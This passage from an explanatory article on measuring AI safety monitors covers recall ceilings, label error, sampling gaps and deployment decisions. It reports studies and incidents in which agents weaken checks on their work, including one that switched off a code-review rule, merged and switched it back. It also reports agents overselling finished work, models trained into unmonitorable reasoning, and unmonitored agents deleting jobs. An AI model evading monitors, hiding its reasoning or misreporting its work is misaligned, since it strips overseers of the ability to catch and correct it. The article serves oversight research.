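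Training can also remove the evidence that monitors rely on. Guan and colleagues rewarded one model when its later actions were hard to predict from its reasoning. Its monitorability fell sharply, at first mainly because it wrote much less. Later it sometimes wrote only filler, such as the single word "Weasel". They penalized a second model for mentioning three topics. It became harder to monitor on only one of the 13 evaluations, so a team that had run just a few of the others would have missed the change. Ordinary training did less damage. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, average monitorability rose early and then mostly held steady, apart from a noticeable drop midway through one.

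Training can also raise these scores. Fu and colleagues used the same monitor throughout, and the upper score of Mistral Small, one of the models they trained, rose from 46 to 76 while its lower score rose from 37 to 62. The new lower score is higher than the old upper score, so uncertainty about which answers the hint caused can't explain the gain, though sampling error might explain some of it.

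A model's inconsistency also limits how well anyone can predict its answers. If it gives its most common answer to a question only 60% of the time, no prediction can be right more than 60% of the time. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, showed other models a question with the model's answer and reasoning, then asked them to predict its answer to a similar question. They used a skill score to measure how much the reasoning improved predictions over a baseline made without it. Three models had skill scores of 30% to 38% before further training, while the estimated ceilings were 64% to 73%. The predictors therefore achieved somewhere between 41% and 60% of the attainable skill.

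Lewis-Lim and colleagues then trained these models to use shorter reasoning. The skill score fell in 11 of 15 cases, and in most of those 11, a lower ceiling accounted for over half of the drop. The clearest example is a model called Olmo predicting diabetes from patient records. The share of its answers that matched its most common answer to the same question fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and the skill score fell from 77% to 12%. Olmo still named blood sugar as the main risk factor in its reasoning, but its answers no longer followed blood sugar reliably. Monitors could still usually detect when a user's views or a misleading cue had changed a model's answer, except when training had drastically shortened the reasoning.

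The estimated ceilings are probably somewhat too high, because Lewis-Lim and colleagues sampled only ten answers per question, which biases them in the same way as having too few annotators does.

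## Deployed monitors, rare misbehavior and a full calculation

In a test set, the misbehavior is known because someone planted it, computed the labels or read the transcripts. A deployed monitor reads unlabeled traffic, nearly all of it harmless. OpenAI and Anthropic run such monitors on the AI agents their own employees use. This monitoring is "offline", meaning the monitor reads a transcript after the agent has acted. People then read some of what it flags.

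People read very little of this traffic. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and that people read about 50. Those figures imply a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If just one in 100,000 contained serious misbehavior, there would be 500 to 1,000 cases a week, at least ten times as many as people could find by reading 50. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's figures that the company escalates between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' transcripts for review.

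### What the companies' tests measure

Anthropic described its monitoring in April 2026, in a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview. One monitor reads only the agent's output, including its reasoning, and another also reads the prompt. A second stage discards 95% of the second monitor's flags as likely false positives and summarizes the most concerning of the rest for researchers. Anthropic tested both monitors on transcripts that it knew contained misbehavior, and also recorded how often they flagged real traffic:

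| Monitor reads | Transcripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | Agents with a hidden side task, chosen for stealth | 96% |
| Output only | Invented reasoning by a misaligned model | 72% |
| Output only | Real internal traffic | 1.2% |
| Prompt and output | Invented dangerous or scheming transcripts | 100% |
| Prompt and output | Anthropic's own test set, after 400,000 tokens of harmless text | 87% |
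| Prompt and output | MonitorBench Hard, after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | 63% |
| Prompt and output | Real internal traffic | 1% |

The second monitor's recall ranges from 63% to 100% on these three tests. Its average recall on real misbehavior depends on how often agents misbehave in each way, which nobody knows. If real attacks look like the invented ones, recall is close to 100%. If they look like the hard benchmark, it is closer to 63%, and if they look like neither, it could be lower. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a review of what the two companies disclose, recommends for the same reason that synthetic attacks should resemble those a real misaligned model might attempt.

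GovAI also objects that a flag shouldn't count as a detection, because later filters can discard the transcript before anyone reads it. In one small test, Anthropic put five attack transcripts into a day's traffic, and the second stage surfaced four of them. That result is consistent with a true pass rate between 28% and 99%. If the monitor flags 87% of attacks, between 25% and 87% of all attacks reach a person. Anthropic regularly changes these filters without checking the effect on recall. In two real incidents, the model accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster, and the pipeline didn't surface either incident even though the monitor had flagged both.

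OpenAI's evidence, by contrast, is that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently reported. GovAI points out that this shows little if employees notice only obvious misbehavior. Suppose there are 1,000 bad transcripts, 200 of them obvious and 800 subtle, and employees report 20 of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. A monitor that catches all the obvious cases and a quarter of the subtle ones would flag all 20 reported transcripts, but its recall would be 40%. If employees had reported a random sample of bad transcripts, flagging 20 out of 20 would be good evidence that recall was above 86%.

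### Traffic that no monitor reads

A monitor can't flag a transcript it never receives. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's later report, lists how much of each kind of traffic the monitors sample. The monitor that reads prompts and outputs receives 25% of consequential tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic that involves tools. The more steps a transcript has, the more likely the monitor is to receive at least one of them. For a ten-step transcript, that likelihood is 94% at a 25% sampling rate but only 2% at 0.2%, so at the lower rate even a perfect monitor would miss 98% of the misbehavior in ten-step transcripts. The commentary adds that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher rating for misalignment risk all occurred on traffic sampled at 0.2%.

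In another incident, an agent outside the monitoring system deleted a large number of jobs, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

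Searching old transcripts has the same weakness. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged for signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

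That is reassuring, but four known incidents are a small test of a search's recall. A method that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the wider search.

### Severe misbehavior in 8,600 coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research organization Transluce, measures misbehavior in real use instead of planting it. It covers 8,600 sessions with coding agents, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff. A judge model, Claude Opus 5, looked for monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens a check on its work without permission, and overselling, in which the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is.

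| | Any evasion | Severe evasion | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 14.7% | 1.9% | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce staff | 0.7% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

In one severe case, an agent switched off the rule that required someone to review its code, merged the code and then switched the rule back on.

Most of Transluce's checks were designed to avoid false positives. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued against every severe verdict, and the researchers revised the judge's instructions after reading the disagreements. Those instructions also told the judge to treat anything unknown as not severe. These checks make the severe verdicts more credible but don't recover severe cases that the judge missed, so the true rates could be well above 2%. The researchers found lies of omission especially hard to catch because spotting them meant checking the entire transcript.

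The 1.9% rate also depends heavily on who contributed sessions. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases (41), perhaps because that user's projects had explicit review rules for agents to break. Without those 41 cases, the rate would be about 1.1%.

The staff sessions provide a rough check on false positives. The judge found severe evasion in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions after rounding, which means at most one case, so its false positive rate on this traffic is probably below 0.13%. At that rate, no more than six or seven of the roughly 95 severe cases in SWE-chat would be false. The real number could be higher, since SWE-chat may contain more situations that look like evasion.

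Transluce also had the judge mark "tough calls", cases where it would expect to find the behavior about half the time if it judged them repeatedly. A tough call is in effect a soft label of 50%. If the judge is right about which cases are tough, every 1% of sessions it marks adds half a percentage point to the Bayes error. Publishing the number of tough calls next to the rates would be an easy first step toward estimating a ceiling.

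### When label errors outnumber the misbehavior

Severe misbehavior in 2% of sessions is common by the standards of internal monitoring. At lower rates, labelers' mistakes can swamp the real cases.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain misbehavior, a base rate of 0.1%. The labelers miss 10% of the bad transcripts and wrongly label 0.5% of the harmless ones as bad, so they find 90 real cases and add about 500 false ones. A perfect monitor flags exactly the 100 real cases. It matches 90 of the roughly 590 positive labels, so its measured recall is about 15%.

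The labelers are just as careful in every row of this table:

| Base rate | Real cases labeled bad | Harmless cases labeled bad | Measured recall of a perfect monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 450 | 95% |
| 1% | 900 | 495 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

When 0.1% of transcripts contain misbehavior, a monitor that actually catches 60% of it and flags 1% of harmless transcripts has a measured recall of 10%, so it looks almost useless if the ceiling is assumed to be 100%.

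The correction for faulty weather observations would recover the true figures if the team knew the labelers' error rates exactly. But these labels barely narrow down the true figures, because labelers who wrongly flagged 0.59% of harmless transcripts instead of 0.5% would produce the same 590 positive labels even if there were no misbehavior.

Rechecking the positive labels works much better. Suppose a second reviewer, with the same error rates but independent mistakes, reads the 590 transcripts labeled bad. About 84 stay positive, and 81 of those are real. This takes 590 extra labels and raises a perfect monitor's measured recall from 15% to 97%. But the two reviewers together miss 19 of the 100 real cases. The perfect monitor flags those 19 too, so its measured precision is only 81%. A monitor that misses the same 19 cases would score better, for the same reason that reviewing only a guard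 model's failures inflates its score.

### Attainable recall with known probabilities

Recall has a useful ceiling only at a fixed false positive rate. Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 transcripts that fall into three groups, and that it can't tell transcripts within a group apart:

| Group | Transcripts | Chance of misbehavior | Expected bad | Expected harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,700 | 0.2% | 19.4 | 9,680.6 |
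| Ambiguous | 200 | 30% | 60 | 140 |
| Blatant | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 169.4 | 9,830.6 |

The operator accepts a false positive rate of 1%, which allows about 98 false alarms. By the Neyman-Pearson rule, the operator catches the most bad transcripts within that limit by first flagging those most likely to be bad. Flagging blatant transcripts catches nine bad ones for every false alarm. Ambiguous transcripts yield 0.43 bad ones per false alarm and ordinary transcripts only 0.002, so the operator should flag all of each group before moving to the next.

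1. Flag all 100 blatant transcripts. This catches 90 bad ones and uses 10 false alarms, which leaves 88.3.
2. Flag as many ambiguous transcripts as the remaining false alarms allow. All 200 would cost 140 false alarms, so the monitor can flag 88.3/140, or 63%, of them. It has to choose these 126 at random, and they contain 37.8 bad ones.
3. Add up the results. The monitor catches 127.8 of the 169.4 bad transcripts, so the attainable recall is 127.8/169.4, or about 75%.

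The ceiling depends a lot on how many false alarms the operator will accept:

| False positive rate | Transcripts flagged | Attainable recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98 | 52% |
| 0.5% | 156 | 63% |
| 1% | 226 | 75% |
| 1.5% | 296 | 88% |
| 5% | 642 | 89% |

Raising the false alarm rate above about 1.5% catches almost no additional misbehavior. The remaining 11% of the misbehavior is in ordinary transcripts, and the monitor could catch it only by flagging nearly everything.

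Now take a monitor that has a recall of 60% at a false positive rate of 1%. Flagging 1% of transcripts at random would catch 1% of the misbehavior, so 1% is the floor:

$$\text{ordinary skill} = \frac{0.60-0.01}{1-0.01} = 0.60 \qquad \text{attainable skill} = \frac{0.60-0.01}{0.755-0.01} = 0.79$$

The monitor covers about four fifths of the distance from random flagging to the ceiling its inputs allow. However, random flagging is an easy baseline. A keyword rule that flagged only the 100 blatant transcripts would have a recall of 53% with 10 false alarms. Measured from that rule, the monitor covers only about 31% of the distance to the ceiling.

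### The same calculation with an uncertain ceiling

Nobody hands a safety team the true probabilities. Suppose the team knows that blatant transcripts are bad 90% of the time, but can say only that the chance is between 20% and 40% for ambiguous transcripts and between 0.1% and 0.4% for ordinary ones. Repeating the steps above at each extreme gives:

| Ordinary | Ambiguous | Attainable recall | Attainable skill at 60% recall |
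|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40% | 83% | 0.72 |
| 0.1% | 20% | 80% | 0.74 |
| 0.2% | 30% | 75% | 0.79 |
| 0.4% | 40% | 71% | 0.84 |
| 0.4% | 20% | 66% | 0.90 |

The attainable skill is therefore between 0.72 and 0.90. It depends more on the ordinary transcripts than on the ambiguous ones, though the ambiguous ones attract the most argument. Raising the ordinary probability from 0.1% to 0.4% lowers the attainable skill by about 12 points, while raising the ambiguous probability from 20% to 40% increases it by only three or four, with the other group held at its central value in each case.

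The monitor's own recall is also uncertain. If the 60% comes from catching 30 of 50 planted attacks, the 95% interval runs from 46% to 72%. Even with the ceiling fixed at 75%, the attainable skill could range from 0.61 to 0.96. Combining both uncertainties gives a range from 0.55 to more than 1. No real monitor can score above 1, so the combinations of recall and ceiling that produce such values must be wrong.

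The range changes if the team measures recall by counting real cases among the monitor's flags. Suppose it has confirmed 102 hits and is unsure only about the ordinary transcripts:

| Chance of misbehavior in ordinary transcripts | Monitor's recall | Attainable recall | Attainable skill | Bad transcripts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 64% | 80% | 0.79 | 58 |
| 0.2% | 60% | 75% | 0.79 | 68 |
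| 0.4% | 54% | 68% | 0.79 | 87 |

The undetected misbehavior lowers the monitor's recall and the ceiling by almost the same proportion, so the attainable skill stays at 0.79 even though the number of missed cases rises by half. A skill figure can therefore be precise even when the amount of missed misbehavior is very uncertain.

### Which labels to buy

A team with money for 1,000 careful labels could spend them on a random sample of the 10,000 transcripts. It would expect to find 17 bad ones, and its estimate of the total number of bad transcripts would have a standard error of about 39. If it instead labeled all 300 blatant and ambiguous transcripts and a random 700 of the ordinary ones, the standard error would fall to about 16. A purely random sample would need about 4,000 labels to match that.

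The random audit of ordinary transcripts is the only part of the budget that can reveal misbehavior the monitor doesn't flag, and the ceiling depends on how much of it there is. The audit is tempting to cut because its 700 labels would turn up only one or two bad transcripts on average. If the auditors wrongly label 0.5% of harmless transcripts as bad, they will also report three or four false cases, so an expert should recheck every positive.

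Repeat labels can measure disagreement and slips, but they can't show whether the agent misbehaved if the transcript leaves that out. Without the full codebase, Transluce's researchers couldn't always tell how much a skipped test mattered, and some users seemed to have tacitly accepted that the agent would bypass a review. An expert who can see the code and ask the user could settle many of these cases with one label each. Repeat labels are more useful when the rule itself is vague, or when the team needs to estimate its labelers' error rates.

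Giving this context to the experts corrects the labels but leaves the monitor's ceiling at 75%. If the monitor also received the context, and it fully resolved the ambiguous cases, the monitor could catch all 60 that are misbehavior without any of the 140 false alarms. The ceiling would rise to 89%, and the attainable skill of a monitor still at 60% recall would fall from 0.79 to 0.67.

Soft labels from language models would be much cheaper than any of these, but Ushio and colleagues warn that good ones are still difficult to get.

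Using a judge model to stretch a small number of true labels has limits too, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved. In the methods they study, a judge labels a large number of cases, and the team uses a smaller set with true labels to estimate and remove the judge's bias. The saving depends on ρ (rho), the correlation between whether the monitor is right and whether the judge agrees with it. With the best possible method and unlimited judge labels,

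$$\frac{\text{true labels needed with the judge}}{\text{true labels needed without it}} = 1-\rho^2$$

If the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge saves at most half of the true labels. For example, if a monitor and a judge are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, ρ² is 0.39, and a team that would have needed 1,000 true labels still needs about 610. If the judge were right 99% of the time, the team would need about 100. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, savings of more than half were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

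Skipping the correction can reverse the ranking of monitors. Suppose a judge grades several yes-or-no monitors, and each of them is right whenever the judge is right. A better monitor is then right in more of the cases the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those correct answers as errors, so better monitors get lower scores. Even a judge that usually agrees with the truth can distort the ranking. Dorner and colleagues calculate that a judge would need to agree with the true scores more than 99% of the time to guarantee the right order for models that differ by a couple of percentage points.

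This limit applies to true labels on randomly chosen cases. A team can still use a judge to decide which transcripts people should read, as in the 300 and 700 split above. A judge that knows more than the monitor could also bring larger savings, for instance if someone has told it which attack to look for.

### Should relative skill influence deployment?

Attainable skill is useful because it separates a bad monitor from a hard problem. The monitor in the example has a recall of 60% and catches 102 bad transcripts. Rejecting it for falling short of 100% would mean catching none of them unless a better monitor exists. The ceiling also shows where improvement could come from. A perfect monitor with the same inputs would catch another 26 bad transcripts, and extra context could add 22 more. Attainable skill also makes it fairer to compare two monitors that watch different agents, since one agent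 may leave much clearer evidence than the other.

But the harm comes from the misbehavior a monitor misses. This monitor misses 68 bad transcripts, and the best possible one misses 42. If each miss could mean a leaked customer database, neither an attainable skill of 0.79 nor one of 1.00 is a reason to deploy a monitor.

Attainable skill can also rise when safety gets worse. Suppose a new agent stops writing down its reasoning, so the attainable recall drops from 75% to 55% and the monitor's recall drops from 60% to 50%. Attainable skill then rises from 0.79 to 0.91. A company that used attainable skill as its deployment test would get a better score for building an agent that is harder to monitor.

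The tolerable number of misses depends on the threat. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model that attacked at all would probably attack more than once, which gives its monitors several chances to catch it. Even if the model chose the attack rate most likely to produce exactly one attack, it would make exactly one only about 37% of the time. A monitor with 60% recall and three independent chances catches at least one attack 94% of the time. But if the attacks all exploit the same blind spot, the second and third chances add nothing. Offline monitoring also comes too late to prevent irreversible damage, so GovAI wants companies to report how long detection takes.

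The team should therefore decide whether to deploy based on the expected number of missed cases and the harm each could do, accounting for the uncertainty about ordinary transcripts. If the expected number of misses is too high, attainable skill helps the team decide what to change. At 0.40, the team should work on the monitor, but at 0.95 a better prompt or a stronger monitoring model will barely help. The team then needs to give the monitor more evidence, take permissions away from the agent or block risky actions before they run.
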